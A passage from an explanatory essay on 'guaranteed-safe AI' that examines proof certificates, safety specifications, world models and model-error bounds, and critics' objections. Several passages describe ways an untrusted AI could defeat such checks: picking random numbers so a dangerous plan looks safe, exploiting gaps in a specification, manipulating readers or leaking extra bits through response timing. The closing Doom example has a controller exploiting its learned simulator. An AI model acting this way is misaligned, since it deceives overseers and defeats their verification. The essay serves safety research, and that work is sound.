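In all these examples, once somebody had found the function, somebody else could check it with school algebra. Dalrymple borrows the term "certifying algorithm" for a program that supplies, along with its answer, enough extra information for a very simple second program to confirm the answer. For example, if a program reports that a large number isn't prime and gives two factors, multiplying them confirms this, however the program found them.

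Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the same asymmetry when they let an untrusted AI write proofs. An invalid proof fails the check and wastes only the operators' time. The checker is short enough for people to review, so they don't need to read the proof itself. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues accept level 9 for formal proofs.

It is less clear how to do this for estimates based on random sampling. For these, Dalrymple's revised thesis proposes a certificate that records every step of the computation, including the random numbers. The checker confirms that each step is valid and that the numbers match a public source of randomness. Without the public source, an AI could choose numbers that make a dangerous plan look safe.

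Even when the checker is small, the trusted base also includes the model, the specification and the axioms of the formal language, which the checker accepts as given. There is also pressure to make checkers larger. In her May 2026 version of Dalrymple's thesis, Nora Ammann calls for checkers that work in parallel and close to the language model, so that fleets of AI agents can propose and test proofs quickly. People must review or verify every component that makes the checker faster, unless a simple checker repeats the work afterwards.

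### Neural certificates

Algebra was enough for the incubator because one equation describes the whole system. When the controller is a neural network and the system has many interacting variables, nobody can guess the barrier function or supermartingale. Researchers instead train a second neural network to serve as one, and call it a neural certificate. Some of these certificates show both that the system will probably reach a target and that it will probably avoid danger on the way.

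Training adjusts the second network until the conditions hold at the states in the training data. This doesn't produce a certificate, because the conditions could still fail at other states. The verifier must then show that they hold at every state in the region. If it finds a state where they fail, training and verification repeat with that state added to the data. Ammann wants the programme's software to store certificates together with the models they refer to and to feed such counterexamples into the next search.

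She describes neural certificates as a promising alternative where a conventional proof may be infeasible, such as for a neural network that controls a power grid. She argues that AI can do the compute-heavy search while the check still takes little compute, but she gives no example of a system of any size that anyone has certified this way.

Checking a certificate can take a lot of computation. Because the certificate is a neural network, confirming that its conditions hold everywhere means verifying a network, the task that still limits the tools in the yearly competitions. The work also grows quickly with the number of variables. If the verifier divides the range of each variable into 100 parts, the incubator has 100 cells to check, the car has 10,000 (for distance and speed), and a system with six variables has a trillion. Better methods use large cells wherever the conditions hold by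 a wide margin, which greatly reduces the work but doesn't remove the growth. A neural certificate can therefore be far easier to check than to find and still take too much computation to check for a system the size of a power grid.

### Writing down what is safe

The incubator's specification set a temperature limit. Many requirements also concern order and time, such as keeping the incubator's door locked until the temperature is back below 40 degrees. Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Probabilistic versions can require, for instance, a probability of at least 0.99 that the deviation stays below 5 degrees throughout the next 24 hours.

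Dalrymple and colleagues contrast such specifications with the reward functions that AI systems are often trained to maximise. A specification can express things that a reward function typically can't, such as what would have happened otherwise. It also has to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely. For example, an AI can fully meet a requirement to keep a deviation below 5 degrees, but an AI that has to maximise a score with no upper limit always has a reason to go further.

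Harm is the hardest thing to specify. Dalrymple's limit of one in ten thousand on harm compares two runs of the world model, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing. Everything unknown, including the weather and other people's decisions, turns out the same way in both runs. The limit therefore concerns harm to individuals, not total harm. Suppose traffic in a town injures somebody on 1% of days, and an AI traffic controller would prevent all of these injuries but cause a different one on 0.1% of days. The town would have a tenth as many days with injuries, but the controller would still fail because it would cause injuries at ten times the limit.

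An AI that does nothing always passes, so the requirement must be paired with a separate one for usefulness. "Doing nothing" also needs a definition, because new harm is measured against it. For a controller that already runs a power grid, doing nothing might mean a blackout. If a blackout would harm nearly everyone, hardly anything the AI did could count as new harm, and the specification would permit almost any behaviour.

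The appendix to "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines harm causally, without using inaction as the baseline. The definition uses a causal model, a set of equations for how variables affect one another, which lets one change a variable and work out the effects. The model also gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and includes a default utility, which represents how well things normally go in such a situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one.

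The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a rescue drone hovers over a drowning swimmer and doesn't drop its float. Under the definition that compares an action with doing nothing, the drone has harmed nobody. Under the causal definition, hovering caused harm if the default utility for a swimmer near a rescue drone is, say, 0.9, because the swimmer's death has a utility of 0 and dropping the float would have saved the swimmer. If the modeller sets the default at 0, on the grounds that nobody could expect a rescue, hovering caused no harm. The causal definition makes clear that the moral judgement lies in the choice of default, but leaves that choice to whoever writes the model. The appendix presents the definition as a starting point and calls its use in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

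### A loose specification and a strong optimiser

When a concept like harm is hard to define, engineers often use a measurable proxy. Proxies track the real thing in normal conditions but can stop tracking it when someone optimises hard for them, which economists call Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate to constrain an AI that plans well.

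If one in a million of the plans that pass a specification is dangerous, an AI that picks a passing plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a dangerous one. An AI that looks for the most productive plan may pick a dangerous one every time, because neglecting something the specification doesn't protect is often what makes a dangerous plan productive. The verifier would issue a valid certificate in both cases. Unlike a flaw in a proof, a gap in the specification becomes more dangerous as the AI gets better at searching.

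One response is to demand more than safety requires, for example that the AI have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. Such specifications exist in theory, but they rule out much useful behaviour. Another is to ask only that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. The paper also argues that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for, so they share this problem. That is a fair reply to advocates of rival methods, but the certificate still guarantees only what the specification covers.

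The April 2025 call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme describes certificates that show a solution is unique as well as correct. If only one plan satisfies the specification, a powerful AI cannot choose among passing plans for reasons of its own. But a specification that allows only one plan has to settle every detail that matters, including how much weight to give cost, speed and each kind of risk, so people would have to write down even more of what they want.

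## Can the physical and human world be modelled well enough?

The incubator's world model was one line of algebra. An AI that ran an electricity grid or designed drugs would need a far larger model. The third criterion in the definition of guaranteed-safe AI would require that model to cover every effect that bears on the specification. Critics doubt that anyone can write such a model for the most serious dangers. Proponents answer that the model can be crude, provided it errs by allowing too many possible outcomes.

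### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would give if built successfully. The table applies the levels to an AI that controls an insulin pump for a person with diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar to a dangerous level.

| Level | World model | For the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world sit in the training data and the AI's design | The AI learned its doses from patient records, and nobody wrote down how sugar responds to insulin |
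| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot read | A neural network predicts the next day's sugar levels |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test against models of their own | The system proposes many sets of equations for meals, insulin and sugar, and researchers check that it gives enough weight to the textbook set |
| 3 | One or more causal models that experts have audited in full | Diabetes specialists read and approve every equation and probability |
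| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A proof connects the equations to the physics and chemistry of the patient's body |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | The program never orders more than 2 units of insulin in an hour, whatever the readings |

People can judge a level 1 simulator only by its predictions, and many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations unlike their training data. At level 2, people can compare the machine's models with their own, but a system that gives due weight to the textbook equations may still include poor models among its other candidates. At level 3, experts audit all the candidates, which takes a lot of their time.

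Level 5, which looks like the best, is available only for specifications that don't depend on the world. The cap of 2 units holds in every possible world because it concerns the program's own orders. But it doesn't keep the patient safe, since 2 units may be right after a meal and dangerous if the patient skipped dinner. Connecting the dose to blood sugar requires a model of the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect one system to mix levels, for instance level 5 for its sensors and a much lower level for people's behaviour. They also place models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, which seems generous, because their examples include epidemic simulators and nobody has derived the course of an epidemic from the laws of physics. Level 3 would fit a good epidemic simulator better.

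### What makes an abstraction sound

An abstraction replaces the full state of a system with a coarser description. It is sound if the coarse model allows everything the real system can do.

Suppose the pump's battery holds up to 100 units of charge, and the pump uses between 5 and 8 units an hour. The true charge can be any number from 0 to 100, but the model has only four labels: "high" for more than 50 units, "medium" for more than 20 and up to 50, "low" for more than 0 and up to 20, and "empty". The modeller works out which labels are possible an hour after each one. A high battery loses at most 8 units in an hour, so it still has more than 42 and is either high or medium. A medium battery still has more than 12, so it is either medium or low. A low battery may stay low or become empty.

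There are two ways to get from the true charge now to a label an hour from now. One is to let the battery run for an hour and then read off its label. The other is to read off the label now and look up what the model allows next. The abstraction is sound if the second way allows every label that the first can produce. Dalrymple and colleagues define this for systems that change at random, and the condition is roughly

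f ; a ⪯ a ; g.

Here f describes how the real system changes, a gives the coarse descriptions of a real state, and g describes how the coarse model changes. The semicolon means "followed by", and ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side allows.

With this model a verifier can prove that a battery now labelled high will not be empty within two hours, because the fastest it can drain is to medium after one hour, low after two and empty after three. The real battery is safe for six hours, since even six hours at the highest rate use only 48 units. The provable time is four hours shorter because the model does not record where in each band the charge lies. It therefore allows a battery with 90 units to become medium an hour later, which is impossible. Bands 10 units wide would raise the provable time to five hours, but the verifier would then have more states to check.

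That kind of mistake is harmless. If the modeller had instead forgotten that a medium battery can become low, the verifier would wrongly conclude that the battery never runs down.

The 5 and the 8 are measurements. At level 4, someone would have to prove them from the physics of the battery and the pump, and prove every other figure in the model too.

### Do the rules exist?

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), three months after the joint paper appeared, that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete set of formal rules that a prover needs. In his view, a proof that a drone cannot hurt anyone would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were within reach, it should be easy to think of examples. Carmakers use formal verification on the models inside self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it will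 not crash.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view of physics, writing that there is good reason to think today's best theories are completely accurate in certain domains. The theories are incomplete where gravity and quantum effects both matter, but these conditions appear irrelevant to present AI systems. A proof from the known laws would therefore apply to a real machine, provided that the specification also forbids the machine from leaving the conditions in which the laws hold. This requirement is one reason the approach has an upper limit on AI capability. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann's answer to Dickson and other critics, restricts the approach to AI that cannot discover new physical principles by computation alone.

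Dickson and his opponents can both be right here, because knowing the laws doesn't mean anyone can work out their consequences. An exact quantum description of 50 particles with two states each takes 2^50 numbers, or about a million billion. For 300 particles, it takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations, but even these take a lot of computation. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation that was perhaps the most advanced of its kind at the time. It followed one especially simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

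Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building the model in steps, as physicists do when they explain a fluid by its molecules, the molecules by their atoms, and so on. Level 4 would require a proven bound on the error of each step, which engineers rarely have. They take the viscosity of an oil or the strength of a steel from laboratory measurements, which can support a sound model as long as the true value stays in the measured range. The guarantee then depends on the measurements rather than on a proof from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues call the level 4 approach "very ambitious" and expect the computations to be immense.

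Ammann's example of a workable shortcut is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its makers trained it entirely in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. Adding three springs to the simulation approximated this well enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simple model can be very useful, but not that it is sound, and Ammann says the springs have no certified error bound. The robot can miss a few balls without harming anybody, but a verifier needs the model to be right in exactly the cases where the robot misses.

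### How much must one measure?

A model needs a starting state as well as rules. Dickson argues that measuring this state is often the most difficult and expensive part of modelling a real system. His example is a map of about one-millionth of a human brain, which took Google's researchers several years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the general point in a footnote. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physics alone. They propose inferring these facts from data and accounting for the remaining uncertainty in the proof.

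Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data. A verifier may only need to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a rough measurement may be enough for that.

Whether a model is accurate enough depends on whether small errors shrink or grow over time. The incubator halves any deviation within an hour, so an error of 1 degree in the starting temperature shrinks to about a thousandth of a degree in ten hours. In a system that doubles deviations every hour, an error of a thousandth grows to about 1 in the same time. Measuring the starting state a thousand times as precisely would extend the forecast by only ten hours. Systems that amplify small errors in this way are called chaotic if they also keep moving within a limited range. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit domains where chaos dominates.

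Some properties of chaotic systems can still be proved. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, and nobody can predict for long which way its arms will point. But if it is released from rest, conservation of energy guarantees that its centre of mass never rises above its starting height. A verifier could certify a limit on that height, but not on the position of the lower arm. So in any domain, it matters whether the dangerous outcomes can be provably limited, like the height, or not, like the arm's position.

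### People as sets of behaviours

Many world models have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would amount to an AGI. They would therefore model each person as a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to check all of them.

For example, a warehouse robot might need 4 seconds to cross an aisle where someone is working. The specification requires that the worker not reach the crossing point while the robot is there. If the model allows workers to walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, the verifier lets the robot cross whenever the worker is more than 6 metres from the crossing point. If workers may also jog at 3 metres per second, the distance becomes 12 metres. If they may sprint at 10 metres per second, it becomes 40 metres, so in a 30-metre aisle the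 robot can never cross while anyone is there.

Any of the three models may be sound, depending on how the workers behave. The narrow model allows the robot to be useful, but its guarantee no longer holds if somebody runs to answer a phone. The wide model's guarantee holds in almost any situation, but the robot spends most of its time waiting. A modeller can sometimes avoid this trade-off by changing the machine, for example by using a slower robot that stops within a few centimetres of an obstacle. The specification can then allow people to do whatever they like, because the robot's brakes protect them.

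No similar trick is available when the AI acts on people by talking to them. Someone who reads a message might do nothing or might do something terrible, and if the set of possible reactions includes both, the verifier will reject every message. If the set excludes some reactions, somebody must justify the claim that no message can cause them. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety.

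The problem arises even for more limited systems, because an AI might manipulate the people who read its answers. A reader of Ammann's post asked how one could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another reader pieced together an answer from the post, which was to assume that no message with fewer than N bits of information can manipulate a person, and to accept a solution from the AI only with a proof that it is the only one. The AI can then choose only between giving the solution and declining, which conveys one bit. The same reader noted that the AI might send further bits through the time it takes to answer, and that nobody knows a good value for N. The proposal is an example of how crude a sound model of people would have to be, and it would confine the AI to problems with provably unique solutions.

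Crowds are easier to model than individuals. Suppose each of a million homes has a 1% chance of running a 3-kilowatt kettle in any given minute, independently of the others. On average, 10,000 kettles draw 30 megawatts, and the total is rarely more than 1 megawatt above or below that. This is the law of large numbers. Ammann says the approach suits human behaviour where something like this law applies. The law fails to give a reliable prediction when people act together. If a tenth of the homes switch on their kettles when a popular programme ends, they draw 300 megawatts.

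### Is the objection too general?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their answers is that a model should include uncertainty about its own accuracy, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee.

This deals with one of Dickson's complaints. He describes advocates as hoping for proofs of a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe objected, in a comment on the essay, that the specification may itself allow some probability of harm, and the definition in the 2024 paper supports this objection. But Dickson had already said that rough estimates would be a more reasonable goal, though worth much less. A DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time would be unacceptable, so the approach is valuable only if the bound is both small and well founded.

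It is hard to make a model both sound and useful when the uncertainty concerns things that nobody has thought of. A modeller can include an unknown reaction rate, or two rival theories of a disease. But to cover every unknown mechanism, the set of possibilities would have to include nearly everything, and no action would pass. Such a sound model is called vacuous. Not all sound models are vacuous, since the battery model is sound (if the 5 and the 8 are right) and still useful. One comment under Ammann's reply therefore goes too far in calling the idea of a non-vacuous sound model "risible". Engineers also write adequate models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as they do for aircraft controllers. Outside such settings, the proponents offer proposals but no finished model.

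A second answer to the objection is that if an AI could be dangerous enough to worry about, it must be possible to model the world. In many of the worst scenarios, an AI reliably carries out long, complicated plans. The argument is that it could do this only if it could predict the results of its actions.

The argument gives some reason to doubt that the world is too chaotic to model. But it shows at most that a good enough model exists somewhere inside the AI, possibly as billions of parameters that nobody can read. It doesn't show that people could write that model down, or get the AI to write it in a form they could trust.

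The planner and the verifier also need different knowledge. A thief can get into a building by knowing that one guard takes a break at three, but the owner has to know about every door, window and guard to prove that no thief can get in. An AI can likewise choose plans that stay within the part of the world it understands, while the verifier has to account for side effects everywhere the specification applies. Reliable action also doesn't always require prediction. A taxi driver crosses a city every day by looking and reacting, without a model of the traffic.

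An AI can also be dangerous without being reliable. If it tries a thousand harmful plans, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%. The world could therefore be too unpredictable for any verifier and still be predictable enough for an AI to cause harm this way.

The paper's last answer is that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. Ammann adds that it is not obvious that guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions, or more doubtful ones, than other approaches. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, thinks making the beliefs explicit achieves little. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the approach only moves the problem, since somebody now has to convince him that the model matches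 reality. He would rather people spent the time directly listing what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't.

Unlike such a list, a formal model lets a verifier work out all the consequences of the assumptions people have agreed on, including ones that no member of the team would have noticed. This is very useful for a complicated machine with well-understood parts, because the surprises come from how the parts combine. Where the parts themselves cause the surprises, as in much of biology, the verifier adds little, and Hatfield-Dodds is right that the effort belongs elsewhere.

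For ordinary accidents, experience can justify more confidence in a system than any available model could. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieves pain long before anybody knew how it works, because they could watch patients take it. So Dalrymple and colleagues go too far when they write that if nobody can make a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. Their claim is much more plausible when a clever adversary chooses the cases, because evidence from experience assumes that future cases will resemble past ones.

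### What may a DNA synthesiser make?

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence of letters in a computer file, and both sides of the dispute use it as an example. Hatfield-Dodds reads Tegmark and Omohundro as proposing that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans. In his talk he says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He reckons about 40% of human RNA (the molecule that cells copy from DNA) is unknown. Researchers recently found that some RNA in the gut assembles itself into rectangles, and nobody really knows what it does there. A proof would also have to include quantum chemistry.

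Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark assume a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and are not proposing to judge automatically which sequences are safe. The proof has to show only that a rogue AI cannot make the machine produce anything else. The world model then covers the machine, its software and the ways someone might tamper with them, but not the human body.

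This proposal is much better than the one Hatfield-Dodds attacks, but it is narrower than what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023. In their example of the terrorist group, the AI that designs the virus would need a proof that its design is safe for people, and no list can provide that for a new molecule. The 2024 joint paper by Dalrymple and colleagues includes both the narrow and the broad version. It counts synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex model. A few pages later, it describes a screening system that has to reject any sequence that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. This system relies on a model of how molecular structures relate to disease. The critics are right about the screening system but have said little against the synthesisers.

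Synthesisers are useful largely because they can make new sequences, and with a list of permitted sequences the board would have to rule on each one. The guarantee would then depend on the board's unproven judgement of the biology. A list of forbidden sequences would interfere less with research but would be easier to evade. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it in one letter and about 4.5 million that differ in two, and many of these may work as well as the original. A buyer could also order harmless-looking pieces and join them in a laboratory.

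Ammann suggests an approach between the list and the simulated body. She argues that one can guarantee a virus cannot infect people without predicting how often a patient will cough. One would take every protein the virus encodes and every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test errs on the side of caution, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

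This over-approximation is clever because it replaces modelling years of illness with answering very many small questions of the same form. If a virus has 30 proteins and the relevant cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, there are 90,000 pairs to check. However, the test is sound only if surface proteins are the only way into a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface, so the model would have to include those too. The test would also miss sequences that do harm without infecting cells, such as the gene for a toxin that somebody produces in bacteria and then releases. Each pair needs a proven bound, not just a good prediction. Ammann says the full scheme, which adds a stock of antibodies and a monitoring system, is too hard for current capabilities.

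### Why a power grid is easier

Ammann names electrical grids as a good fit. A specification for a grid can be short: the frequency of the alternating current, nominally 50 hertz in Europe, must stay close to that value, because large deviations make equipment disconnect. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down as they give up some of the energy of their rotation, and the frequency falls at a rate of

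f × P / (2E) hertz per second,

where f is the frequency, P is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. If a grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses a gigawatt, the rate is 50 × 1 / 200, or a quarter of a hertz per second. Without any response the frequency would reach 49 hertz in about four seconds.

For this specification, a verifier needs the largest loss the grid has to survive, the stored energy, and the speed at which batteries and reserve plants respond. The cause of the power station's failure and the uses of the electricity don't matter. Engineers designed the generators, operators meter them constantly, and consumers can mostly be modelled in aggregate. A full model would also have to cover voltages and the limits of each line, which is much more work, but the laws for these are well known too.

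| | Grid: keep the frequency in range | Synthesiser: make only sequences on the list | Synthesiser: make nothing harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Laws of circuits and rotating machines | How the machine turns a file into DNA | How any sequence may affect any person |
| Starting state | Meter readings, stored energy, reserves | The list and the state of the machine | The biology of everyone exposed |
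| People | Total demand, including sudden surges | Board members, and anyone who can open the machine | Anyone who might alter, combine or release the product |
| Left out | Sabotage, several failures at once | Hazards the board missed, pieces joined later | Every mechanism that biologists have not yet found |

People can name the gaps in the first two columns and perhaps close them. For example, a grid model can allow for two failures at once if operators keep more reserves running. The gap in the last column has no known size, so no one can calculate a safety margin for it.

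A critic commenting on Ammann's post complains that advocates defend the approach's feasibility by citing closed, well-understood domains, but its importance by citing the dangers of advanced AI in general. Ammann replies that safe grids, water supplies and software would leave a hostile AI with fewer ways to do damage, and that narrow applications could together cover many areas. This is a reasonable case for doing the work, but it doesn't address effects that pass from one domain to another. For example, an AI that schedules production for a thousand factories could satisfy every limit in its own model and still start all their machines in the same second. The grid would then be safe only if its model already allowed for a surge of that size.

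## What is the guarantee worth when the world model is wrong?

The water tank from the first section shows what happens when the world does something the model leaves out. The level starts at 50 units and has to stay between 10 and 90 for 24 hours. The verifier certified a constant outflow of 3 units an hour on the assumption that the inflow stays between 2 and 4. If it rains upstream and the inflow is 5 all day, the level rises by 2 units an hour. After 20 hours it reaches 90, where we assume the tank overflows.

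The certificate remains valid while water runs over the side, and anyone who checks it again that evening will find every step correct.

A false assumption doesn't always do harm. If the inflow had been 4.5 all day, which is also above the guarantee's limit of 4, the level would have ended at 86. The worst case in the model was 74, which left 16 units of room in the tank, enough for a steady inflow of up to 4⅔.

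### Four ways for a model to be wrong

| Error | Example in the tank | What the model would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The inflow reaches 5, and the model stops at 4 | A wider range of inflows |
| Wrong initial state | The gauge reads 50 when the level is 70 | A range of starting levels |
| Wrong causal structure | The inflow depends on the valve, and the model treats the two as unrelated | Every inflow that some valve setting could cause |
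| Missing variable | The tank leaks, and the model has no term for a leak | An unexplained gain or loss of water |

A modeller who knows which parameter is doubtful can easily guard against a wrong value with a conservative over-approximation. With inflows from 2 to 5 in the model, the verifier rejects an outflow of 3 and accepts only 3⅓ to 3⅔. The range of inflows cannot be made much wider, however. The limits are 80 units apart, so a constant outflow can pass for 24 hours only if that range is at most 80/24 = 3⅓ units wide. If the modeller allows for inflows from 2 to 6, only plans of 20 hours or less can pass.

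Errors in the initial state are often easier to tolerate. With an outflow of 3, every starting level from 34 to 66 is safe, so the plan stays safe if the gauge is wrong by up to 16 units. In this tank, a gauge error of 10 units makes the forecast 10 units wrong all day, while an inflow error of 1 unit makes it 24 units wrong by the end.

Wrong causal structure is harder to notice. Suppose a factory downstream pumps a third of the water it receives back into the stream above the tank. For a year the operators kept the outflow at 3 units an hour, the factory returned 1, and the total inflow ranged from 2 to 4. The model fits all of that year's records. When a storm is forecast, the AI proposes an outflow of 6 to lower the level by at least 20 units in ten hours. In the model the inflow still never exceeds 4, so the level falls by at least 6 − 4 = 2 units an hour and the plan passes. But at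 an outflow of 6 the factory returns 2 units an hour, the inflow can reach 5, and the level may fall by only 10 units in the ten hours.

An over-approximation can allow for this error without modelling the factory, but it must include every inflow that any valve setting could cause. If the valve goes from 0 to 6, those inflows range from 1 to 5, and no constant outflow passes the check for a whole day any more. The modeller also has to suspect that the valve affects the inflow, since the records don't show it.

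To allow for a missing variable, the modeller can add a term for unexplained gains or losses of water. An outflow of 3 leaves room for two thirds of a unit an hour in either direction, which would cover a small leak. Nobody can measure how large this allowance should be, because it stands for things nobody has thought of. Some missing variables don't affect the water level. If a chemical spill poisons the water, the level stays within its limits. Widening the ranges doesn't help, because the model has no variable for poison and so a specification can't forbid it.

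### A bound for a model that is usually right

Even a careful modeller will leave some errors in. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for them in a footnote. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a policy is safe in the model for n steps. Then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is right there, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε too, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². By the same argument, it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In a run where the model is right at every step, it allows everything that happens, so the proof covers the run.

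If ε is 0.001 an hour, a one-day certificate guarantees that the tank stays safe with a probability of at least 0.999^24, or about 0.976. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the guaranteed probability falls to about 0.00016. For a 99.9% guarantee over a year, ε must be about 1.1 in 10 million an hour, which means that the model can go wrong only about once in a thousand years.

Issuing a new certificate every morning doesn't change this, because 0.976 to the power of 365 is again about 0.00016. Daily renewal helps only if somebody uses it to correct the model.

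The bound is the minimum probability that the tank doesn't overflow. At 0.00016, the proof gives little reason to think the tank will last a year without overflowing, but it doesn't show that an overflow is almost certain. The calculation assumes that a single wrong hour makes the tank overflow, as it would if a dam broke upstream. If somebody could show that a wrong hour never adds more than 1 unit beyond what the model allows, the one-day plan would still be safe with any 16 hours wrong, though that limit would be another assumption about the world that could be wrong.

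Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a version for models with probabilities. They compare two systems in which, roughly, whatever one may do next, the other does something equivalent with a probability at most ε lower. The probability of any observable event over k steps then differs by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general.

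This result shows that model error can add far more risk than the verifier's bound allows for. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the model is at most one in ten thousand for a day, and ε is again 0.001 an hour. The real probability can be as high as 0.0001 + 0.0237, or about 2.4%. Nearly all of that comes from model error, so proving a tighter bound within the model would barely lower the total. For model error to add no more than another one in ten thousand, ε would have to be about 4 in a million an hour, or one wrong hour in 27 years.

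Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the errors compound instead of adding up. They track the overlap, which is the share of probability that the model and reality still have in common. At least 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so it can shrink towards zero but never below it. Older analyses added the errors, which over long periods counts more than all of the probability as wrong. Over one day both methods give about 2.4% (24 × 0.001), and they differ noticeably only over long periods.

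### Where would ε come from?

In this formula, ε has to hold at each step given everything that has happened so far, so using an average error rate can give the wrong answer. Suppose a crew upstream flushes a pipe every 1,000 hours and floods the stream for an hour. The model is wrong in one hour out of a thousand, and using that average as ε gives a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 hours without an error. The real chance is zero, because 999 hours after the last flush, the probability of an error in the next hour is 1.

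Seasonal changes cause a milder form of this problem. If ε is 0.01 per hour in the wet season, a one-day certificate issued then is worth 0.79, regardless of the yearly average.

ε must also hold under the policy that the AI has chosen. The tank's records came from an outflow of 3, and they show nothing about the factory's response to an outflow of 6. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound for learned models that makes this dependence explicit. It has one term for the error of the model and another for how far the chosen policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Because errors compound, the survey notes, some researchers run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

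Someone then has to justify the value of ε. If a model's errors are independent and none occurs in 3,000 hours, or about four months, we can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.001. Showing that ε is below 1.1 in 10 million with the same confidence takes 26 million hours without an error, or about 3,000 years. Observing hundreds of identical tanks at once could shorten this, but otherwise the justification has to come from an argument, for example that the pipe is too narrow to carry more than 5 units an hour. ε is then largely the probability that the argument is mistaken, which instruments can't measure.

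A world model can have good average accuracy and still be unreliable for planning. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing learned world models, found that models' prediction accuracy correlated poorly with how often planners using them succeeded. Successful and failed attempts had largely the same range of prediction errors, which suggests that the failures came mainly from situations unlike the training data.

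### Why search makes errors matter more

The AI chooses its plan, usually because the plan scores well on some measure. This changes how much an error in the world model matters, compared with a fixed plan, as assumed so far.

Suppose letting water out of the tank costs money, and the AI looks for the cheapest plan that passes. The verifier accepts constant outflows from 2⅓ to 3⅔, so the AI proposes 2⅓. The worst case in the model then ends at exactly 90, and any steady inflow above 4 makes the tank overflow. An outflow of 3 would have prevented overflow for steady inflows up to 4⅔. The AI needs no bad intentions to choose the riskier plan, because a safety margin costs money and a search for the cheapest plan removes it.

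The effect is stronger when the model gives a single best estimate for each plan. Suppose 1,000 plans would each really cost 100, and the model's estimates are right on average but have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A planner that picks the lowest estimate picks the plan whose cost the model underestimates most, and that estimate will typically be about 68. With a million such plans, the lowest estimate will typically be about 51, but the chosen plan will still cost 100.

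Search can also invalidate an honestly measured ε. If a model is wrong in one situation out of ten thousand, its ε is 0.0001 for a plan that meets all situations equally often, but 1 for a plan that returns to the bad situation every hour. Lobel and Parr require their limit on the error to hold in every state and for every policy, and under that condition no search can do worse than the bound. But records alone can't establish the condition, because they never include every action in every state.

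### The agent that put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early demonstration. It uses a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die in it. Together, the two networks formed a playable imitation of the game. A controller with only 1,088 parameters then trained entirely inside this imitation.

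In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. This worked only in the imitation of the game, so the policy looked excellent there and failed in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied a setting called temperature, which controls how random the imitation is:

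| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
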